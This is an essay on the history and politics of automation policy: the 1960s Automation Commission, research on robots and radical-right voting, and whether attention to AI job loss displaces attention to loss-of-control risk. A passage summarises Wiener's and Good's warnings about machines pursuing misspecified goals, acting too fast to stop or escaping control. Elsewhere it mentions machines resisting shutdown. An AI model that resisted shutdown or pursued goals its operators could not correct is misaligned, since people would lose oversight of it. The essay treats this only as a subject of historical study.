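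Congress had already passed a law to help depressed areas in 1961 and another to retrain the unemployed in 1962. Ben Seligman, research director of a shop workers' union, was unimpressed by the results. He reported in the magazine Commentary in 1964 that about 65,000 people had enrolled for retraining the year before, 27,500 had received it, and 17,000 had put it to use. Congress had hoped to retrain 400,000 within three years.

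### The law of August 1964

The idea of a commission came from several senators. The U.S. Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) reprints their drafts. In July 1963 Jacob Javits proposed a body to study workers displaced by automation and other economic changes over the next ten years. Philip Hart's more hopeful bill that November concerned how the country could use new technology to meet the needs of its communities. Joseph Clark, who chaired the Senate's employment subcommittee, wanted to combine these and two later bills into one good bill. He also hoped the commission would consider how disarmament might affect employment.

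Johnson signed the law on 19 August 1964. The fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, joined later and dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because his company sold them. According to Akst, Bell had already called it "silly" in 1956 to predict that unattended factories would turn out goods that a jobless population could not buy.

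The Department of Labor provided the offices, and the secretaries of labor and commerce led a committee of senior officials that advised the commission's members. The committee included the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the director of the arms control agency. These three knew about rare disasters but were there to discuss automation, and the CIA's representative on the White House subcommittee in 2016 was in a similar position.

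The historian Andrew Meade McGee interprets the episode as politicians enlisting economists. In the summary of *Confronting Automation*, he describes an administration that wanted authoritative guidance while interest groups clashed, but got heavily contested and sometimes contradictory advice. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out in December 1966 that only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists. This is weak evidence against McGee's interpretation, because the other twelve signed a report whose central argument came from economics.

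### Weak demand and the queue for work

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress separated how many people were out of work from who they were. It blamed the high number on weak total demand, meaning that households, firms and governments together were not buying enough to keep everyone employed. It thought technology did much to decide which workers, industries and towns suffered. The commission summed this up as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

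Their reasoning is mostly arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and the number of workers also rises, the country has to produce and sell more just to keep unemployment where it is. A fall in working hours reduces the growth it needs. For the years ahead, the members expected roughly the following:

- output per hour would rise by 2.8 percent a year
- the labour force would grow by 1.9 percent a year
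- hours per worker would keep falling slowly, as they had in the past, by 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year

The economy therefore had to grow by about 4.3 percent a year (2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4) to stop unemployment from rising. It had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long. With growth of 3.5 percent, unemployment would have risen from 4 percent to about 8 percent in five years, even if machines improved no faster than they had since the war. The members recommended that the government cut taxes or spend more whenever private demand fell short.

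The commission pictured the labour market as a queue. Employers hire first from the front, where they place the people they find most attractive, judging them by schooling, skill and, often, race, sex or age. Total demand in the economy determines how far down the queue they hire. A training course may move one worker forward, but if there are no more jobs than before, she only passes someone else. This weakens the case for relying mainly on retraining, as many governments did after 2013. The commission still wanted much more education, partly because a better-trained workforce is more productive.

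Seligman had predicted that the 1964 tax cut would do little for people whose skills nobody wanted. Over the following year, the unemployment rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent for workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent for college graduates. The least educated workers gained most, which is strong evidence against his prediction. The Vietnam War complicates the test slightly, but military spending also adds to demand, so the war weakens the case for tax cuts in particular more than the case for raising demand in general.

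Unemployment fell from about 5 percent when the law passed to 3.8 percent when the report came out in February 1966, and by then the fear that had produced the Commission was fading. Howard Bowen, the chairman, insisted that the issues were just as urgent as before.

The Commission's members were too confident that neither the public nor officials would let demand grow slowly again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics based its projections for 1975 on 3 percent unemployment. The actual rate that year was 8.5 percent, after an oil shock and a deep recession, and computers had little to do with the increase. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books had identified part of the difficulty in 1966, when he asked how a government could keep its extra spending from being absorbed by higher wages and prices. The Commission had no good answer, and nobody else found one quickly in the 1970s.

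### Public jobs and an income floor

The commission's members wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for people whom employers would not hire even in good times. They suggested starting with about 500,000 full-time jobs at a cost of $2 billion and adding more each year for five years. They estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills, which was more than the average of 3.9 million people unemployed in 1964.

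The commission also wanted a minimum income for families, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, in which the tax office pays people whose income is too low to tax. At the time, a family of five owed no tax whether it earned $500 or $3,500. Under one version, the government would pay such families 14 percent of the tax allowances they could not use. A family with allowances of $3,500 and earnings of $500 would have $3,000 unused and receive $420. If it earned another $100, it would lose only $14 of the payment, whereas under the welfare rules of the day it could lose $100 in benefits. This version would have cost about $2 billion a year, and more generous ones over $20 billion.

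The Triple Revolution committee wanted a guaranteed income because it thought work was disappearing. The Commission rejected that forecast but proposed a similar policy, on the grounds that some people could not work and the country could now afford to support them. Its programme nonetheless went well beyond what the White House proposed in December 2016, and in 2014 Conversable Economist called it "fairly extreme" by the standards of the day.

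Congress adopted some of the Commission's proposals, mostly years later. It paid for public service jobs under laws passed in 1971 and 1973, and ended them in the early 1980s. The House passed President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income in 1970, but the plan failed in the Senate. Congress created a federal minimum income for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972, and a tax credit for low-paid parents in 1975. In 1974 it set up insurance for private pensions, which the Commission had suggested studying. The states still run the public employment offices that the Commission wanted to make federal. The Commission also recommended two free years of education after high school for everyone, an idea that President Obama revived in 2015.

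The Commission does not deserve credit for all of this. The public jobs of the 1970s were a response to new recessions, and the negative income tax already had well-known advocates, including the economist Milton Friedman.

### The warnings of Wiener and Good

Two mathematicians had meanwhile described a danger other than job loss. One of them, Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had worried about job loss first. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he compared automatic machines to slave labour, arguing that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept their conditions. He expected worse unemployment than in the 1930s. He had written to Reuther about this in 1949, sixteen years before Reuther took his seat on the Commission.

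In 1960 Wiener published an article in *Science* about machines that learn. He argued that a machine might act so fast that by the time its operators understood what it was doing, they could no longer stop it, so they would need to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

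Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and can only do what people have instructed it to do. This is true in a sense, but it does not answer Wiener, because the war machine he described follows its instructions exactly.

In 1965, while the Commission was meeting, I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could start the cycle of self-improvement that the White House described in 2016, which Good called an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one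 before 2000.

The Commission's main volume doesn't mention either man or the possibility that people might lose control of machines. Its members discussed computers as tools that could match workers to vacancies, store medical records and help doctors with diagnoses. They did know that technology could be catastrophic. In his introduction, Bowen listed annihilation by "the bomb" among the fears it had raised, before pollution, anonymous city life and unemployment. He thought the fear of unemployment was probably the one most responsible for the Commission's existence.

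Congress had asked the commission to look ten years ahead, and the members kept to that limit. One of their studies of 20 major innovations found that the average time from discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after 1945. The members concluded that almost anything likely to matter economically by 1976 must already be in commercial development. No one was developing Good's machine commercially, so by this test they could leave it out.

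The case that officials habitually turn one fear into another is therefore weaker than it looks. They can do so only if they have encountered the original fear, as the White House had in 2016. The senators in 1964 were worried about unemployment from the beginning, when several million people were out of work, and Wiener's second warning had gone to readers of a scientific journal rather than to a Senate committee. He had sent his first warning to a union leader who could act on it, but it is hard to think of an equivalent person for the second.

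The two inquiries resemble each other more clearly in their attitude to speed. Bowen wrote that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technological progress, and the Commission saw a public interest in reducing resistance to it. Seligman had complained that the government wanted to help displaced workers mainly because they were potential Luddites. In 2016 officials still wanted faster progress and feared a public backlash. Both attitudes leave little room for considering a danger that might call for delaying the technology.

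Most members of the Commission favoured one idea that might have helped, a permanent body of distinguished citizens to forecast social change and set out the choices. Philip Sporn of the American Electric Power Company objected strongly, calling it a threat to a free society. Nobody created the body in that form. Congress opened an Office of Technology Assessment with a narrower job in 1972 and closed it in 1995.

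### Old scares and a fable about horses

In the 2010s economists cited the automation fears of the 1960s to reassure people. In *Is This Time Different?*, slides for a talk at the National Academies that December, Furman (2016) put a recent news story about robots taking jobs next to others from 1980, 1960 and 1935, and an 1812 poster offering a reward for information about Luddite attacks near Leeds. The next slide showed that unemployment had no clear trend between 1901 and 2016. Under the heading "We Need More AI", a theme of his speech that July, he listed basic research, a workforce to develop AI, competition, privacy and cybersecurity, but did not mention keeping AI under control.

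The record Furman presented is good evidence that new machines do not usually cause lasting mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence that the people who worried were wrong, because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. Another of his slides showed that the share of American men of prime working age who were working or looking for work had fallen further since 1990 than in almost any other rich country. Akst cites an estimate that median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for those who had not finished high school. Trade and other changes contributed to these declines, along with technology.

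The best argument against relying on such records predates Furman's slides. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked readers to imagine a commission on the employment of horses, appointed in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had been rising for as long as anyone had counted, and they were eating better and working shorter hours. The members would have projected that these trends would continue. But cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and after 1910 the demand for horses collapsed. No amount of government spending could have prevented this. For a while the statistics would have looked encouraging, because farm output per horse rose sharply as the number of horses fell.

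People differ from horses in ways that matter here. They can learn new trades, and they buy most of what the economy produces. They can also vote, as the reviewer noted, and he thought voters would never allow the same thing to happen to them. He was more concerned about who would get the income. A horse that owned shares would have done very well out of the tractor. He thought the Commission had avoided the question of how machines change the bargaining strength of workers and owners, which is close to the later worry about gradual disempowerment. (He also accused the members of avoiding the term "technological unemployment". They do use it, once, at the start of their second chapter.)

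The fable shows only that a long run of good years cannot rule out machines replacing people. How useful the 1960s are as a guide to AI depends on whether the new machines are more like the Milwaukee-Matic, which replaced 18 people at particular tasks, or the tractor, which was better at nearly everything horses were used for. The pace of change may also differ. Researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and ChatGPT appeared five years later, so an official who looked only at what was already in commercial development in 2016 would have missed it.

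None of the scares on Furman's slides involved a machine that could resist being switched off, so their passing is not evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. A person could accept everything Furman said about jobs and still agree with Good about that risk.

Herbert Simon, who had been too optimistic about computer chess, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Yet in his reply to Heilbroner, which Akst quotes, he argued that people were wasting worry on automation that they should save for "real problems". His examples included poverty and the Bomb, but not machines escaping control.

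### What talk of automation may have hidden

Some historians think the argument about job loss drew attention away from other things happening to workers. In *Labor's End* (2021), Jason Resnikoff argues that managers in the 1950s and 1960s used the word "automation" for many changes that simply made people work harder or faster. He thinks unions and the left put less effort into improving bad jobs because they expected machines to abolish them eventually.

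In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav attributes the shortage of good jobs in recent decades mainly to slow economic growth, which he says results from too many factories around the world competing to sell similar goods. He argues that people blame robots because output per worker rises faster than total output, but that the real problem is that total output is hardly rising. This is very close to the Commission's own reasoning, although Benanav doubts that government spending can restore growth.

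The Commission only partly fits Resnikoff's account. Its members devoted a chapter to the working environment, asking employers to design machines around the people who use them and to consider paying factory workers a regular salary, as they already paid office staff. But the members left nearly all of this to employers and unions. Two of the businessmen, Sporn and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, objected to any improvement that would reduce overall productivity.

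The Commission's members disagreed more seriously about working hours. A union official at a plant with a Milwaukee-Matic had told *Life* that 60 percent of his members would lose their jobs without a shorter working week. Johnson specifically asked the Commission to consider how long people should work per day, week, year and lifetime. After many hours of debate, its members could not agree on any meaningful recommendation, and they unanimously decided not to publish their differences.

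## Did voters push governments towards automation?

Unlike the members of the Automation Commission, the politicians they advised had to win elections. Displaced workers can vote, and a government that ignores them may lose office. Hardly any voter before 2023 had lost anything to a machine that escaped human control. Politicians may therefore have taken up job loss because of its electoral salience, meaning how much it affected the way people voted, or how much politicians believed it did.

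This explanation combines three claims that people often conflate: exposure to automation changes votes, voters blame machines for their trouble, and politicians acted because they believed one of these things. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the other two are much harder to show.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) tested whether the parts of the United States that gained more industrial robots had moved further towards Donald Trump. Carl Frey had co-written the Oxford estimate five years earlier. The three counted machines that can weld, assemble or pack without an operator, but not software, so they studied an older kind of automation than the AI in the White House reports.

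The robot figures covered whole industries, so Frey and colleagues estimated each area's exposure. For every industry, they multiplied the national increase in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 by the share of local workers in that industry, then added up the results to get the area's score. If car makers added ten robots per thousand workers and a fifth of an area's workers made cars, the car industry would add two to the area's score. They compared the scores of 722 local labour markets with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

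Each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain about 2 percentage points larger. But places with more robots also tended to be more rural and less educated, and to have higher unemployment to begin with. When Frey and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, including competition from Chinese imports, and compared only counties in the same state, the figure fell to about 0.5 points, which was still statistically significant.

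### Robots elsewhere as an instrument

Such adjustments work only for differences that researchers have measured. A factory may buy robots because business is booming, or because a strong union has made labour expensive, and booms and unions can both affect votes directly. Economists try to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of robots in a place but has no other effect on how people there vote. A common choice is the number of robots that the same industries install in other countries.

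Imagine a country where, before robots spread, car makers employed 30 percent of workers in some regions and 10 percent in the rest. Car makers abroad then add ten robots per thousand workers, and other industries add none. From this alone, one would expect about 3 new robots per thousand workers in the car regions and 1 in the others. Suppose the real averages turn out to be 2.5 and 1, and the radical right gains 6 points in the car regions and 3 points elsewhere. The estimated effect is then:

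(6 − 3) / (2.5 − 1) = 2 percentage points per robot

The calculation uses only the difference in robots that one would expect from foreign factories' use of robots and each region's earlier mix of industries. Factories that bought robots because of a local boom hardly change the result, because local booms should be about as common in both groups of regions.

The method still depends on the assumption that, without the robots, the car regions would have voted like the others. If car makers were in trouble everywhere for another reason, such as new fuel rules, researchers using this method would mistake the resulting votes for an effect of robots. They can adjust for the other causes they think of, but they cannot prove that none is left. The method also doesn't show what voters were thinking. A welder who lost his job to a robot would look the same in the data whether he blamed the robot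 or Mexico.

### Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania

Frey and colleagues used two instruments, one of which combined each area's industries in 1980 with the growth of robots in American industry. With that instrument, they found that each extra robot per thousand workers raised the Republican vote share by about 1.3 points. At average exposure, that accounts for about 1 of the 5.9 points Republicans gained in the average county. But the instrument still used American robot data, so a shock to a whole American industry between 2011 and 2015 could have affected both the robots and the votes.

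The other instrument avoided this problem because it was based on robot use in ten European countries, but after all the adjustments it predicted American robot use very poorly. Its F-statistic was 1, and economists often want at least 10. The resulting estimate was 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

Frey and colleagues used the 1.3-point estimate to recalculate the election result as if exposure had grown more slowly. The table gives Trump's lead as a percentage of votes, so a negative number means a win for Hillary Clinton.

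| | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Trump would still have won the 270 electoral votes he needed if exposure to robots had been 75 percent lower. He would have lost only if the number of robots had barely grown, and then only because Clinton would have won Pennsylvania by 0.01 percent, or roughly 600 of 6 million votes. If the true effect of robots were 3 percent smaller than the estimate, he would have kept Pennsylvania and the presidency even then. The standard error was far larger than that, at 29 percent of the estimate.

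Frey and colleagues compared counties with more robots to counties with fewer, which cannot show how the whole country would have voted if it had fewer robots. They asked readers to interpret the exercise carefully. The study is good evidence that robots helped Trump in places with many of them, but weak evidence that they made him president. The election was so close that many things could each have decided the result.

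### The radical right in Western Europe

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 national elections in 14 European countries between 1993 and 2016, using robot adoption in other countries as an instrument for regional exposure. Radical-right parties won about 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions with one standard deviation more exposure to robots, a large effect given that they averaged only 5.7 percent. Without the instrument, the estimated effect was about half as large. Anelli and colleagues think this is because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties.

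They also measured the exposure of individual voters to automation. A voter's current job can hide that exposure, because somebody who loses a secure factory job to a robot and becomes a cleaner in a fast-food restaurant now has a job that robots do not threaten. So Anelli and colleagues estimated which job a person of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have had in the early 1990s, and multiplied the automation risk of that job by the growth of robots in the country.

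The study measured automation risk with the scores behind the Oxford estimate, so the doubts about those scores apply here too. As a check, it also used a score based on a 1997 survey that asked people whether new technology would create or destroy jobs. Among about 98,000 voters, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points with the Oxford scores and 1.3 points with the survey-based score. The more exposed voters were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

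In a later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that the result held after they adjusted for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. This addresses the concern that the method picks out less educated people who already disliked immigration. However, in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig described automation as one of several processes behind the change in voting.

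The voters who respond to automation are often not the poorest. In 11 West European countries, people in the jobs most at risk of automation were about 4 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people in jobs with no risk. The link was clearest among people who said they were coping on their present income. Among those who found it difficult to live on their income, higher risk was not linked to a measurable increase in voting for the radical right. This pattern looks more like fear of a future loss than anger about a past one. If so, a frightening forecast could change votes before any jobs are automated, and a government would have a reason to respond to the forecast as well as to the unemployment figures. But these surveys compared different people at one time, so they cannot rule out that people with certain views tend to choose certain jobs.

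The effect on the left is less clear. Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties, and a loss for those that favour trade. Jane Gingrich, whose 2019 paper PoliSciData summarises, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that exposed workers were more likely to vote both for right-wing populists and for the mainstream left. She also found that public spending and labour regulation did little to change this, and that where they mattered, they strengthened both tendencies.

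Stanig suspected that the decline of trade unions had helped turn economic distress into support for the right. A later paper by Anelli and others offers some support for this. In 15 countries between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weaker ones. Unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, and they would also have been well placed to tell ministers that their members were worried about machines.

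### The people who gained

Workers who benefit from new technology also vote. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Gallego, Kurer and Schöll combined British surveys that had interviewed the same workers repeatedly with data on the computers, software and communications equipment in each industry between 1997 and 2017. This let them check whether a worker's pay and politics changed as her industry became more digital.

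When an industry's digital equipment rose by £1,000 per worker, graduates working in it earned about 40 pence more an hour. They became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservatives, 1.5 points more likely to support whichever party was in government, and 0.6 points more likely to vote. Workers with no qualifications earned 16 pence less an hour. There are signs that they moved towards the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party, but they made up only about 4 percent of the later sample and the estimate is very imprecise.

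The winners also outnumbered the losers. Graduates and people with A-levels, the British exams at the end of secondary school, made up 61 percent of the sample in 2015, and the clear losers about 20 percent. People with A-levels did, however, also face a slightly higher risk of unemployment. A government that cared only about votes could have concluded that it should speed up the technology.

British parties do not seem to have thought that automation would win or lose them many votes. Gallego and colleagues found that it was a marginal topic in party manifestos. Labour, the party with most reason to speak for displaced workers, gave it particularly little attention, while the Conservatives discussed it somewhat more and almost entirely as an opportunity.

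### What voters blamed

Trump hardly mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign, according to Frey and colleagues, although he promised to bring back mining and factory jobs that machines had taken over long before. He was therefore an unlikely choice for voters whose jobs were exposed to automation if they wanted a candidate who would deal with robots.

In a 2014 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation and two news organisations, Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work could name many reasons for their situation, major or minor. Jobs lost to technology were included by 35 percent, jobs that had gone overseas by 32 percent, and a lack of good jobs by 66 percent. Frey and colleagues overstate this result in their introduction, where they cite the survey and write that more than a third of unemployed people who were able to work called automation a "prime reason" for their situation.

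Many people say they are worried about robots when interviewers ask directly. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans wanted to limit how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* reports that 74 to 79 percent of each age group in the EU's 2017 Eurobarometer survey agreed that robots steal people's jobs. Among people with little education, 87.5 percent agreed, over 20 points more than among graduates.

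The responses suggest a general unease more than a personal grievance. Agreement was highest among the elderly, most of whom have no job to lose, and lowest among people aged 35 to 44. At every level of education, only about half of respondents thought a robot could do their own job. A fear like this can be very common and still have little effect on how people vote.

Americans also cared more about several other AI problems than about job loss. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults to rate 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. Respondents rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy as the most important.

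Workers threatened by automation may also blame immigrants or foreign trade instead. In a large national survey of the 2016 American election, workers in jobs with a higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after adjusting for party, education and import competition in their industry. The link with wanting to discourage outsourcing was too weak to be sure of. This pattern is consistent with misplaced blame but does not prove it, because the workers were not asked what they thought was threatening their jobs. Anelli and colleagues cite a more direct experiment, in which people planning a company's layoffs chose to lay off more immigrants when the company was introducing labour-saving machines than when it was simply restructuring.

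Zhang, then at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether learning about automation would make people blame foreigners less. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that people who learned about automation at work became neither less opposed to globalisation nor more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), views on immigration and trade stayed the same even when people saw evidence that automation was a much larger threat to jobs. A short message in a survey may be too weak to change long-held beliefs, and a long public campaign might do better. Still, the results count against the idea that the debate about the Oxford estimate created a demand for policy simply by informing people.

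Voters and policymakers care intensely about whether factory workers lose their jobs to robots or to foreign competition. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that the cause should hardly matter, since a better safety net would help the workers either way. They attribute this concern about the cause partly to economic nationalism, which makes losing a job to foreigners seem different from losing one to a domestic machine.

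Politicians can also influence whom people blame. In 2014, according to Pew, Democrats and Republicans both strongly favoured free trade agreements. By 2017 or 2018, after Trump had campaigned against those agreements, more than two-thirds of Democrats still favoured them, but barely a third of Republicans did. Factories do not change enough in three or four years to explain that shift. Radical-right parties could perhaps have turned the same anger against machines, but *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of parliamentary speeches, found that even since 2023 they have not presented AI as a threat to workers.

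So exposure to automation probably did change how people voted, but mostly in ways that gave governments a reason to restrict trade and immigration. Following these voters would not have led governments to write reports about AI and jobs.

### What officials could have known

The dates rule out the simplest electoral explanation, that Trump's victory or research linking automation to voting first prompted these governments to examine automation. The German labour ministry had opened its "Work 4.0" consultation, and the White House had held its workshops and published its first report, before Trump won the election on 8 November 2016. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2017), an early version of the robot study, came out only in October 2017, and Anelli and colleagues released their first European results in July 2019.

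Before the 2016 election, officials could not have been responding to research on it. The jobs report came out after the vote, and the result may have affected its wording or how urgent it seemed, but officials had decided to write it before then.

The dates don't rule out a more general worry about voters, since politicians can notice that people are angry without a statistical study. By the time of the first workshop, Trump was already the presumptive Republican nominee, partly because he had promised to bring back factory jobs. Obama's remark to *Wired* that October shows he thought people were worried about being replaced by machines.

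His farewell address in January 2017, ten days before he left office, comes closer to a direct statement. He warned that laid-off factory workers and others who felt left behind had come to think the game was fixed against them, and that this would make politics more cynical and polarised. In a passage that Frey and colleagues quote, he said that the next economic dislocations "won't come from overseas" but from automation. He clearly thought that economic disappointment was dangerous for democracy and that machines would cause more of it. But he was also correcting voters who blamed other countries, so he was trying to lead opinion on automation rather than follow it.

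The next administration provides a better test because it depended more on votes from the exposed counties than any other government did. If those votes pushed governments to address automation, it should have responded most strongly. Instead, its Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, soon dismissed the threat to jobs, and in 2018 the administration put tariffs on steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods. This is roughly what one would expect if the voters were reacting to the effects of automation without blaming automation for them.

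National AI strategies emphasise skills shortages and foreign rivals, but this is only modest evidence against an electoral motive, because ministers seldom write in an official plan that they are afraid of losing votes. Minutes and memoirs might show more. From late 2017, ministers could certainly have found the electoral argument in research. Frey and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by telling governments to share the benefits of automation more widely to avoid "further populist rebellion". By then, however, officials in Washington and Berlin had already done the work on jobs that an electoral motive is supposed to explain.

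### Andrew Yang's campaign

One presidential candidate, Andrew Yang, did campaign mainly on automation. Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, ran for the Democratic nomination in 2020 and argued that machines were destroying American jobs. He said automation had eliminated four million manufacturing jobs, many in states such as Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and that this was why Trump had won the 2016 election. His main proposal was to pay every adult $1,000 a month.

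Yang believed that automation had changed votes, and he tried to persuade voters to blame it for their troubles. This got him a lot of attention. He went from being almost unknown to appearing in most of the televised debates, and he stayed in the race longer than several senators and governors. But it won him few votes. He was the first choice of about 5 percent of people at the Iowa caucuses and won about 3 percent in the New Hampshire primary on 11 February 2020, and he withdrew that night.

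Yang's campaign is an imperfect test of whether voters cared about automation. The Democratic field was crowded, and many Democrats cared most about who could beat Trump, which did not favour a newcomer. Most of the voters who had moved towards the Republicans because of robots did not vote in Democratic primaries. Some people probably supported Yang because they wanted $1,000 a month, whatever they thought about robots, and others may have shared his fears but disliked his remedy. American unemployment was also only about 3.5 percent that winter, lower than when the Automation Commission found that interest in its subject was fading.

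Even so, a professional politician would not have concluded from the result that campaigning on automation was enough to win elections. The other leading Democrats also wanted to help people with low or insecure incomes, but they could make that case without relying on automation, and they talked much more about healthcare, wages and taxes.

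## Does attention to one AI risk reduce attention to another?

The view that the focus on jobs delayed later policy rests on the claim that attention to job loss reduced attention to other AI risks. Whether it did depends on whose attention one means. Voters can worry about many things at once. An editor has a limited number of pages but can fill them differently the next day. A minister has limited time, and an afternoon spent on truck drivers' jobs is no longer available for other risks.

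Researchers have often conflated media, public and government attention. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) complained in *A Failure to Communicate* that policy researchers used to assume the public cared about whatever the media covered, and that media researchers seldom checked whether coverage changed what governments did. In research on American bills, Wolfe found that media coverage affected how quickly they became law but had no direct effect on whether they passed. Findings about newspaper readers' attention may therefore be weak evidence about ministers' attention.

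### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people worry less about the environment when other worries become more prominent, an idea now called the finite pool of worry. It seemed to fit the recession that began in 2008, when people became more doubtful about climate change. If the same is true of AI, a public frightened about jobs would worry less about machines escaping control.

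The pandemic was a good test because it gave people a large new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change measurably. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents' own families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Of the respondents, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33 percent thought the reverse.

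What people talked about changed much more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Some fall was unavoidable, since shares have to add up to 100. But only about 1.5 percent of tweets contained the word "covid", and that alone would have reduced the climate share only to about 0.143 percent. People had turned away from the subject without becoming much less worried about it. (Large climate protests had probably made the earlier year a busy one.)

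Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They had presented early results in a poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), based on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Attention to terrorism also fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work.

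A new threat can draw attention away from subjects that seem unrelated to it and towards subjects that seem connected. It is not obvious which effect worry about job loss has on attention to other AI risks. Someone who reads that AI may take her job might go on to read about what else AI may do. But if she thinks of job loss as economics and loss of control as science fiction, the two may seem unrelated to her, and worry about the first may draw her attention away from the second.

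Some evidence does favour a finite pool of worry. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw less risk to their health from air pollution in 2022 than in 2018 and 2019, but the researchers surveyed different people each time, first face to face and then online. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, but calls the overall evidence mixed.

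People might also eventually worry less about a risk that loses attention. According to CU Boulder (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that people were more frightened of an environmental risk after paying attention to it even briefly. If so, a risk that hardly anybody mentions for years may come to seem less serious, and a few months of the pandemic would be too short to show this. Evensen and colleagues also suspected that climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people by 2020. Few people had a settled worry about losing control of AI before 2023, so that worry might have been easier to displace, although there was also less of it.

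### Agenda space in government

More people can start worrying about AI without anyone else having to stop. Attention inside government is scarcer than worry, roughly because a country has only one cabinet, and its members have to agree before it acts.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, explain why political attention is scarce. People can think about only a few things at a time. Organisations partly escape this limit by dividing up the work, so that hundreds of committees and agencies can each follow their own subject. But a major change of policy usually needs the president, Congress or the courts, and they can take up only a few matters at once. Other problems have to wait, even if nobody has decided that they matter less. Whether a warning leads to action may therefore depend on how many other problems need attention that year.

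In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024), the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen calls the move from handling many issues at once to deciding on a few a "serial shift". He notes that researchers know less about how the shift affects everything else. It might make the chosen conflicts seem more legitimate, or it might direct attention to the issues left out.

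Even if agenda space is scarce, attention to job loss need not have reduced attention to loss of control. Suppose a cabinet committee has room for 200 papers a year. If its secretaries reserve two of those places for AI, a paper on jobs takes half the space that loss of control could have had. If they rank all the papers together, the jobs paper is one of hundreds competing for a place, and a paper on loss of control is far more likely to be displaced by one on hospitals or a war. One AI risk seriously crowds out another only if officials treat AI as a single subject with a fixed allowance.

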